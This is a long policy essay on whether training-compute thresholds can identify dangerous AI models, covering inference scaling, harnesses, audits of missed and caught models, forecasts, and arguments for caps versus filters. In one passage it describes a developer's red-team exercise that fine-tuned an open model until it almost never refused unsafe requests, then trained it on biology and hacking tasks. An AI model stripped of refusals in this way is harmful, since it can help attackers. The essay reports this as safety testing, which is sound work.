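Developers can also train a model on text written by another model. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such text with GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pre-training budget, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data as training compute, while the US order did not. Neither approach fits newer practices well. The Chinese developer of Kimi K2 used models to create whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Companies also train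 separate reward models to score other models' attempts, and Epoch AI says the compute this takes goes unrecorded.

Imitation alone mostly moves existing abilities into cheaper models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how imitation combined with search could also produce new ones. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero began with a network that suggested moves by something like intuition. The program played 25,000 games against itself while searching many moves ahead, which made it stronger than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had found, and repeated the process with the improved network. Each round used a lot of inference compute to make the network better at playing without search.

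Ord thinks language models might improve rapidly in the same way, especially in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers. If they did, the student model's own training run could look small because most of the compute went into the inference that generated its training data.

### More computing for each task

Whether a user spends inference-time compute on one long attempt or on many separate ones, each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. A run of 50 million tokens on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 therefore costs about

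2 × (37 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^6) ≈ 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP.

That is roughly a millionth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The estimate is rough because long texts require extra calculations, while software can avoid some calculations by storing earlier results. Even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten, the run's compute would be negligible compared with that of training.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how performance on cybersecurity tasks improves with larger token budgets. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the security company Irregular, compared models from before November 2025 with models from that month. The newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million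 to 50 million tokens. Runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

The success rate increased roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The sample was too small to estimate success rates precisely, and the tasks were private.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best recent models, this was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For another recent model, it rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

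The gains also appear in longer exercises. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated networks, where they had to combine many skills in sequence. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no special technical skill to raise it.

The thresholds that Ansari compared leave out this compute, so a regulator who knows only a model's training total cannot tell whether users will let it use 50,000 tokens on a task or 50 million.

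### The software around the model

A language model by itself only produces text. A harness is the software that passes information to the model and carries out the actions its output calls for, such as running a program or searching the web. It may also store notes or shorten a long history so the model can continue working. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, connects a Claude model to programming tools. Building a harness takes programmers' time but hardly any training compute, and compute thresholds do not cover it.

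The non-profit ARC Prize measured how much a harness can matter. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar games that the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model:

| Harness | What carries over between moves | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
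| Provider Adapter | The model's hidden reasoning, with long histories compressed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The better result also took less compute, so extra inference-time compute cannot explain it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. The adapter keeps the model's earlier reasoning, so the model does not have to rediscover the rules at every move.

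OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripling of GPT-5.6 Sol's score to the same two features, retained reasoning and compressed histories. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also suggest that these features raise scores.

Which score to use depends on the question. TNW criticises reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness, because a comparison between models should use the same harness. The higher score matters more for judging how dangerous a model is, because an attacker can use whatever software works best.

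### A measure that combines training and inference

Adding the FLOP used in training to the FLOP used on a task would be pointless, because the training figure is so much larger. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest adding weighted logarithms:

combined measure = a × log(C_tr) + b × log(C_inf)

Here C_tr is training compute, C_inf is inference-time compute, and a and b are weights. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase counts the same whatever the starting number. The measure's proposers acknowledge that it is imperfect and do not give values for the weights.

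Ord offers a rule of thumb that fills them in. Earlier studies suggested that ten times as much inference often helps about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training, which corresponds to a weight between 0.5 and 1 for inference. Ord uses 0.7 for inference and 1 for training. If a user gives a model k times its usual inference, the rule becomes

equivalent training compute = C × k^0.7

where C is the model's actual training compute.

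In an invented example, a developer trains a model with 30 billion active parameters using 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the draft treaty's cap. The model normally uses 10,000 tokens on a task, which takes 6 × 10^14 FLOP. If a user allows it 10 million tokens, k is 1,000. Since 1,000^0.7 is about 126, the model should perform like one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the Californian threshold. The longer task takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used to train the model.

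| Inference, relative to usual | Equivalent with weight 0.5 | With weight 0.7 | With weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 100 times | 9 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 times | 2.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 10,000 times | 9 × 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^27 |

At 1,000 times the usual inference, using a weight of 1 instead of 0.5 changes the result by a factor of about 32. The same uncertainty affects Ansari's claim that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference with inference. Making up that difference would take about 720 times the usual inference by Ord's rule, 100 times with a weight of 1, and 10,000 times with a weight of 0.5.

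The measure is useful for showing that a model below a threshold may perform like one well above it. But it would be hard to write into law, because k depends on the user and can change with every task, so a developer cannot know it when training begins. Ord makes a related objection that current thresholds are meant to separate dangerous models from safe ones, whereas a combined threshold would also depend on how someone uses the model.

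The formula would also have assigned the lower value to the more capable of the two Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3, because the run with the adapter scored higher while using less inference.

### Where extra computing stops helping

A single weight cannot be right for all tasks, because some hardly benefit from more inference. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger inference budgets than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity. Each model made ten attempts at every task.

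| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (practical tasks on a computer) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
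| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains on the two software tests are weak evidence about the value of inference, because the usual budgets were already large and McFadyen and colleagues less than doubled them. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models got more than 600 times as many tokens, which by Ord's rule should equal about 90 times as much training compute, but their scores hardly moved. Gains on FrontierMath varied widely between models, and the researchers used only 12 of its problems.

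AISI finds that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and less where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. Ord adds that it tends to help most with tasks that take people a long time or require careful step-by-step thought.

McFadyen and colleagues tested the role of feedback by having a model answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam repeatedly. Repeated answers added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9 points when they did not. Even the 9-point figure overstates the gain to a user, because the researchers gave credit if any of the model's answers was right, and a user without the solution would not know which one to pick.

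The mathematics of repeated attempts shows why checking matters so much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five hundred give more than 99%. Repeated attempts help only a user who can recognise a successful one. A user who cannot might take the most common answer instead. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues show that for a question with two possible answers, the most common answer becomes almost certain to be right as attempts increase, provided the model is right more than half the time. If the model is right less than half the time, more attempts make the most common answer more likely to be wrong.

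If a model lacks a skill the task requires, p is zero and more attempts don't help. More training can supply the skill, but more inference only gives the model more chances to use the skills it already has. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a theoretical analysis, likewise finds that compute is better used on extra inference than on extra training when the task is easy enough and a good judge selects the answer. This advantage shrinks as the task becomes harder. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, accordingly limits how far inference can extend a model's abilities.

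That limit varies. In AISI's cyber tests, newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. Ord reports that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model without reaching a plateau. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems on a fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts.

The pattern matters for danger because some harmful tasks provide their own feedback. Someone trying to break into a computer usually learns quickly whether it worked, while someone designing a pathogen would need slow laboratory tests. Defenders may also gain less than attackers. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on a test of offensive security but brought no meaningful improvement on a test of investigating attacks. Two tests are too few to establish that defenders gain less, and these two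 differ in other ways besides whether the model attacks or defends.

### Whether large inference budgets need large clusters

Barnett partly defends training thresholds. If a model becomes dangerous only with very large amounts of inference, its user may need a large cluster of chips, and a government that enforces a training cap would already be monitoring such clusters. The user could not escape oversight by moving the computation from training to use.

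Whether this works depends on how much inference the harmful task takes. According to AISI, a model uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a person a week. On a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a billion tokens take about 7.4 × 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips can hold that model in memory, and at full speed they would perform this many operations in a little over an hour. Chips usually run far below full speed during inference, but even at a tenth of it they would take about 13 hours. One task that takes a person a week therefore does not require a conspicuous data centre. Barnett also notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few.

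The defence is much stronger for large-scale harm. 10^24 FLOP of inference would cover about 270,000 runs of 50 million tokens each, and sixteen chips would need about two years at full speed to finish them. Someone who wanted thousands of simultaneous cyberattacks, or a large workforce of AI researchers, would need far more hardware or a cloud company willing to rent it. Ord points out that heavier inference also reduces how many copies of a model a given set of chips can run. If each task takes a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once.

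Even a large inference operation may not need one large site. Training works best when all the chips are in the same data centre, because they constantly exchange information, but separate attempts at a task can run in different places. A government looking for large inference budgets would therefore have to add up the activity of many small clusters, some of which might belong to customers of several cloud companies.

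## Counting dangerous models missed and harmless models caught

An auditor can check a compute threshold by listing models with public compute figures, noting what tests found about their dangerous capabilities, and counting the misses (dangerous models below the threshold) and false catches (harmless models above it). At the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, an auditor would find many probable false catches and no confirmed misses. The lack of confirmed misses is weak evidence that the threshold is safe, because developers rarely publish a model's training compute together with evidence that the model is dangerous.

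### GPT-4 and gpt-oss-120b

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about twice the European threshold. Scher and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for free download in August 2025, at about half the threshold, or 5 × 10^24. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the training run took 2.1 million H100-hours. H100s running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic would perform 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, and real training runs are slower. The model is therefore very probably below the European threshold but above the draft treaty's cap of 10^24.

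The newer model, gpt-oss-120b, is much more capable than GPT-4. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, Epoch AI gives it 139.6 points and GPT-4 125.8. Their uncertainty ranges, 134.5 to 142.7 and 114.6 to 132.7, do not overlap. When the index was new, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, so this gap would mean tasks about seven times as long. The true gap may be smaller, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to common tests.

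If gpt-oss-120b, the more capable model, is also the more dangerous one, the European threshold must be wrong about at least one of the two models. If both are dangerous, the threshold misses gpt-oss-120b. If neither is, it wrongly catches GPT-4. If only gpt-oss-120b is dangerous, it is wrong about both.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that gpt-oss-120b does not count as a dangerous model missed. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as a well-funded attacker could make it. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it further on biology problems, which it could use a web browser to solve, and on hacking exercises.

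They judged the result by OpenAI's "High" level, which for biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High, on all but one of the company's biology tests. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI was deciding whether to release the model, so it had an interest in this result. But in tests it ran with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the retrained model also performed about as well as o3. Epoch AI thinks o3 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. If so, the European threshold separates two models with similar measured ability in biology.

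### The error table

A small audit can use the same High level to define "dangerous". Besides gpt-oss-120b and o3, OpenAI has assessed GPT-4o and ChatGPT agent against it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rates GPT-4o's risk as borderline medium for persuasion and low for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI has treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. A question mark in the table means that these sources give no figure or rating.

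| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch Capabilities Index | OpenAI's High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10^24 | 139.3 | ? |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 5 × 10^24 | 139.6 | Below |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 | ? |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 128.3 | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 127.7 | ? |
| o3 | Probably above 10^25 | 146.8 | Below |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 138.7 | ? |
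| ChatGPT agent | ? | ? | Treated as High in biology |

Each possible threshold then gives a different count:

| Threshold | Misses | False catches | Harmless models left alone | Cannot be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | None confirmed | 3 (gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4o, o3) | 0 | 5 |
| 10^25 | None confirmed | 2 (GPT-4o, o3) | 1 (gpt-oss-120b) | 5 |
| 10^26 | None confirmed | None confirmed | 2 (gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4o) | 6 |

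The highest threshold, 10^26 FLOP, seems to do best only because the one model rated as dangerous, ChatGPT agent, has no compute figure. If it was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, that threshold missed it. Without the figure, the audit can count harmless models caught but not dangerous models missed, so the highest threshold will always come out best.

The count also depends on the definition of danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quotes OpenAI's finding that o1 can help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI still judged the risk from the early versions to be limited, because non-experts would lack the laboratory skills. Epoch AI lists o1 as probably above 10^25 FLOP. It would be a false catch by OpenAI's High standard, but a regulator concerned about help for experts would call it a correct one. Using OpenAI's scale alone also leaves out Claude Opus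 4, because Anthropic rates its models on its own scale. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that model's training compute at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of GPT-4o and several other closed models from their test scores. These estimates are unsuitable for checking whether compute predicts capability, because the reasoning is partly circular and makes the threshold look more accurate than it is. When Epoch AI tried the method on models with known compute, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Qwen2.5 72B above the European threshold, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure of 7.9 × 10^24 was below it.

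A table of missed and caught models cannot include a model that its developer keeps secret. Barnett warns that developers might split a large training run across many small, permitted clusters. A model trained this way would exceed the cap without anyone recording it. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or look for suspicious data traffic between them, though a skilled developer might disguise the traffic.

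### Large models that a smaller one has overtaken

Many more models have test scores than danger ratings. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI places above 10^25 FLOP, 20 have a score on its capabilities index. The smaller gpt-oss-120b scores higher than 14 of those 20, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3 Opus and both versions of Mistral Large. For nine of the 14, the uncertainty ranges do not overlap.

If gpt-oss-120b is below the level of danger that matters, most of those 14 models probably are too. They are the most likely cases of harmless models caught by the European threshold. This assumes that dangerous capability follows general capability, which might not hold for a model that is unusually good at biology or hacking.

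Grok 3 shows that even a threshold of 10^26 FLOP may produce false catches. It took about 90 times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-120b, but its score is one point lower, a difference well within the margin of error. DeepSeek-R1, released a few weeks before Grok 3, scored nearly the same with about a hundredth of Grok 3's compute. R1 and gpt-oss-120b both had extensive reasoning training, which raises scores with little additional compute.

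Old models look worse in any such comparison as time passes. gpt-oss-120b has itself fallen far behind. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs gpt-oss-120b* gives it 12 points on that company's index, compared with 51 for Claude Opus 5. European law defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and by that relative standard every model of GPT-4's age is now a false catch. An absolute standard such as OpenAI's High level is more suitable for judging danger, because a model doesn't become less able to help a criminal when a better one exists.

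### Biology models and the 10^23 line

Executive Order 14110 set a general trigger of 10^26 FLOP and a lower one of 10^23 FLOP for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as gene and protein sequences. The clause includes no reason for the lower figure. A likely reason is that biology models are far smaller than language models, so the general trigger would have missed them all.

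*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) gives the example of RoseTTAFold, a popular model with 130 million parameters that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training took four weeks on eight chips, used at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP, and would have cost about $10,000 in 2023. The general trigger was 270,000 times higher than this FLOP count, and even the special trigger was 270 times higher.

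Few biology models have come close to either threshold. In early 2024, one model appeared to exceed 10^23 operations, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Epoch AI later searched for biology models above 10^25 and found none. A special threshold at 10^23 would therefore have covered a handful of the largest models and left out most of the tools biologists use.

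Nobody knows whether that amounts to many misses. RoseTTAFold is a useful biology model that took little compute to train, but nobody has shown that it is dangerous. General tests cannot settle the question either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspections of AI companies, points out that a model trained on specialised data might be dangerous in its field while scoring poorly on general tests. Most of the tests behind the Epoch Capabilities Index cannot be run on RoseTTAFold.

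The 10^23 threshold also had a loophole. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argues that developers can easily manipulate the definition of a biology model, which often depends on the share of biological data in the training data. A developer with a model of 10^24 FLOP could add ordinary text until biological sequences made up less than half of the data. The general threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then apply instead, and the model would be a hundred times below it.

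A compute threshold low enough to include RoseTTAFold would also cover any laboratory with $10,000 to spend on training. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* therefore doubts that compute controls can work for most such tools.

### How many models the thresholds will catch

A fixed threshold catches more models every year as developers use more compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will have passed 10^26 FLOP.

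They first estimated the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that developers would spend 30% to 40% of it on training models for release. They then divided that amount among large and small training runs in roughly the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP (90% range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP (90% range) |
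|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast agrees with the available counts. Epoch AI counted 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024. Its list up to about the middle of 2025 has 33 models, and the forecast implies about 34 by then. Two of the 33, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, are estimated to exceed 10^26. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models were above 10^25, so the true number may have been as high as 55.

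This is only a weak test of the forecast. The list covers just a few months after the forecast appeared, so it can't show whether the steep growth expected for 2027 and 2028 will happen. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against 2020 to 2023, but they had used data from those years to build it.

A second forecast gives similar numbers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

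That database is also incomplete for lower thresholds. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable enough to be included. Anyone using the database would therefore undercount the models affected by the draft treaty's caps.

The forecasts do not show how many of the 165 models will be harmless. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will probably be much more capable than GPT-4 was, because algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, so catching it may be justified. Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, which would catch 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the regulator's workload stable, but the threshold would rise while the compute needed for any given capability fell, making it more likely that dangerous models would be missed.

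### How much margin a lower cap provides

Heim and Koessler use the term "margin of safety" for a threshold set below the compute of today's most advanced models. An invented example shows what such a margin achieves and what it costs. Suppose that danger begins at some unknown amount of training compute. The best guess is 10^26 FLOP, and the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The chance that danger begins below a cap of C FLOP is then

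Φ(log₁₀(C) + log₁₀(G) − 26)

where G is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the guess was made, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations from the middle. A cap at 10^25 is one standard deviation below the best guess, and a cap at 10^24 is two.

| Cap | Chance that danger begins below it | After a tenfold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2% | 16% |
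| 10^25 FLOP | 16% | 50% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 50% | 84% |

A tenfold gain in efficiency reduces the margin by exactly one order of magnitude, so a government that wanted to keep the chance that danger begins below its cap at 2% would have to lower the cap to 10^23. The margin needed also depends on how uncertain the guess is. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the chance that danger begins below 10^24 would be 16% even before any gain in efficiency.

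A lower cap blocks more harmless models. Suppose developers plan 40 models of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 20 of about 3 × 10^25 and 10 of about 3 × 10^26. By the original guess, the chance that danger begins below each size is 7%, 31% and 69%. On average, the caps would then have these results:

| Cap | Harmless models blocked | Dangerous models allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 54 | 0 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 17 | 3 |
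| 10^26 FLOP | 3 | 9 |

Lowering the cap from 10^26 to 10^25 blocks about two harmless models for every dangerous one it stops. Lowering it again to 10^24 blocks about 14 harmless models for every dangerous one, so this second step is worthwhile only if allowing a dangerous model is at least 14 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the second step would block only about two harmless models for every dangerous one.

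All 40 of the smallest models fall on the same side of the unknown point where danger begins, so these averages combine a 93% chance that none of them is dangerous with a 7% chance that all of them are. A government with a cap at 10^25 would probably see no misses for years, but could then discover dozens at once.

Real developers also differ in skill, so some need less compute than others to train a dangerous model. The 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 orders of magnitude. Adding this spread to the example raises the chance that a typical developer could train a dangerous model from 16% to 20% under a cap of 10^25, and from 2% to nearly 5% under a cap of 10^24. The chance would be higher still for the most efficient developer.

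No one has measured the best guess or its uncertainty, so none of these percentages describes a real cap. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they give this as a reason for a low cap.

### Who pays for each error

When a trigger catches a harmless model, the developer has to test it, write reports and perhaps tighten security, and the regulator has to read the reports. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, argues that thresholds have the advantage of sparing small companies, universities and individual researchers, because only rich developers can afford training runs large enough to cross them. That protection gradually weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler expect more developers with modest resources to cross any fixed threshold, and the same paperwork will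 burden them more than it burdens OpenAI or Google.

Users also lose out under a cap, because they can't benefit from harmless models that nobody may train. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up beneficial uses of AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They put far more weight on missed dangerous models because they think a sufficiently advanced model could cause human extinction. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely would think that stopping one dangerous model doesn't justify blocking 14 harmless ones.

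When a threshold misses a dangerous model, the harm falls mainly on people who had no part in the decision, such as the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic, possibly in another country. Developers suffer only part of that harm, so they have reason to prefer a higher threshold than the public would. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that different groups may differ in how much they tolerate each kind of error.

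Wrongly catching a harmless model is usually easier to correct than missing a dangerous one. In the EU, a developer whose model has passed 10^25 FLOP can try to avoid the heavier duties by showing that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also apply those duties to a model below the threshold, using other criteria such as its number of users. But if the developer has already released a dangerous model for download, neither the developer nor the Commission can take back the copies. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b this way, though that model appears to be harmless.

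## Choosing what a compute number should decide, and what else to measure

A government that has estimated a compute threshold's likely errors must still decide what should happen when a model crosses it. Some researchers would forbid the training run. Others would use the threshold only to choose which models to examine more closely, and critics doubt that a fixed threshold should be used even for that. Much of the disagreement is about timing, because the most informative measures of a model's danger are available only after training.

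### The case for prohibition

Nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then there may be no sure way to delete every copy. Barnett explains that a developer trains a large model on many chips at once, with many copies spread among them, and saves further copies during training. The weights (the values of the parameters) of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a developer that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival government.

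If a government can't remove a dangerous model, it has to control who runs it. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so an unmonitored cluster could hold one of the top open models. Preventing people from running such a model would mean tracking much smaller groups of chips than a ban on training requires.

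Supporters of a cap also stress how little anyone knows about where danger begins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. Barnett adds that a model may be too dangerous to train even if it can't cause a catastrophe itself. It might help someone build a system that could, or someone might modify it until it could. A model could therefore look harmless in its developer's tests and still be too dangerous to train.

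In his 2026 version of the argument, Barnett asks governments to do less than the draft treaty would require. He wants them to keep the ability to impose a cap later, by tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing ways to distinguish training from inference, and requiring developers to report what their models can do. He expects these steps to cost relatively little now. A government could take them without believing that 10^24 FLOP, or any other figure, is the right cap.

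The strongest objection to the cap itself is that people could go on using every existing model, including those far above 10^24 FLOP. The institute notes that AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices with biological and chemical weapons. The treaty would do little about that kind of misuse. Its main benefit is protection against much more capable future systems, which the institute fears most. Someone who worries mainly about terrorists would therefore get less protection from the same restrictions.

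A rule could also require developers to pause at intervals during training and test the model. This would help if the tests were reliable, but by the time a test revealed a danger, the developer would already have the dangerous model. The cap avoids that problem only if it is low enough. The institute admits it is gambling that its cap, 10^24 FLOP, is too little to produce superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins.

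### Lowering the cap and restricting research

Better training methods let developers build more capable models under a fixed compute cap, so the draft treaty lets officials lower the cap quickly. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's governing council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could block approval.

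This power would help only for a limited time. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, the cap would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP within about two and a half years to keep that capability out of reach. The draft's monitoring begins at 10^22 FLOP. Eventually the cap would have to cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

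They therefore propose to restrict research as well, though they concede that this is controversial and normally a bad idea. Besides steady progress, they worry that a single discovery can bring a sudden jump, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone saved as much compute as about two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might also need so little compute that no cap would affect it.

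The restrictions would cover research into better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to train across scattered clusters, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. An international research division would classify each restricted activity as "controlled", which governments would monitor, or "prohibited". Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

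To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose projects resemble restricted research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to the most advanced work. Intelligence agencies could plausibly follow a group of that size. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more have basic technical knowledge of AI, so officials could not watch everyone who might have a useful idea.

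As a second safeguard, anyone training above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code. The experiments behind the original transformer used far less compute than that, so inspectors would not have noticed them. Under the draft, however, nobody could have used the transformer in a larger legal run until officials added it to the list. The list would therefore slow the use of a new method even if nobody had prevented its discovery. It would not stop someone from using the method below 10^22 FLOP or on hidden chips.

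The exemption for applications would be hard to apply because officials would have to recognise which narrow methods will turn out to be general, and the inventors often don't know that themselves. The transformer, for example, began as a method for machine translation, which an official in 2017 might reasonably have classified as a harmless application.

Scher and colleagues offer several precedents for limiting research. A 1946 American law makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen produces it. In 1979, *The Progressive* planned to reveal the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The resulting case might have led the Supreme Court to rule on whether the law violates free speech, but the government dropped it. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain experiments with recombinant DNA.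 These cases show that research can be limited, but knowledge of how to train AI models was already widespread in private companies when the draft by Scher and colleagues appeared.

Barnett still thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months, but he says the restrictions could fail in two ways. States might refuse to open classified research programmes to foreign inspectors, and AI systems might become able to do the research themselves, in which case interviews with human researchers would reveal little. These weaknesses matter for the whole case for prohibition, because its supporters regard a cap without research restrictions as temporary.

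### The case for using compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler argue that crossing a threshold on a crude measure of risk should bring only light duties that a regulator can later lift, and that burdensome, lasting duties should wait for better evidence. Training compute is a crude measure, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the developer's data or code. They would therefore use it to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, and then use the test results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

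Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site more thoroughly. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society. A platform doesn't become dangerous when it gains its 45-millionth user, but a closer look is more likely to be worth the effort for platforms above that size.

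Koessler and colleagues give compute the same limited role. They would make dangerous capabilities the main trigger for safeguards and use risk estimates to help decide which capabilities count as dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published in 2025 after the American order was revoked, still treats compute as a filter and says the threshold must come with a mechanism for updating it. It adds that, without any new law, a court could consider a model's training compute when deciding whether its developer should have foreseen a harm.

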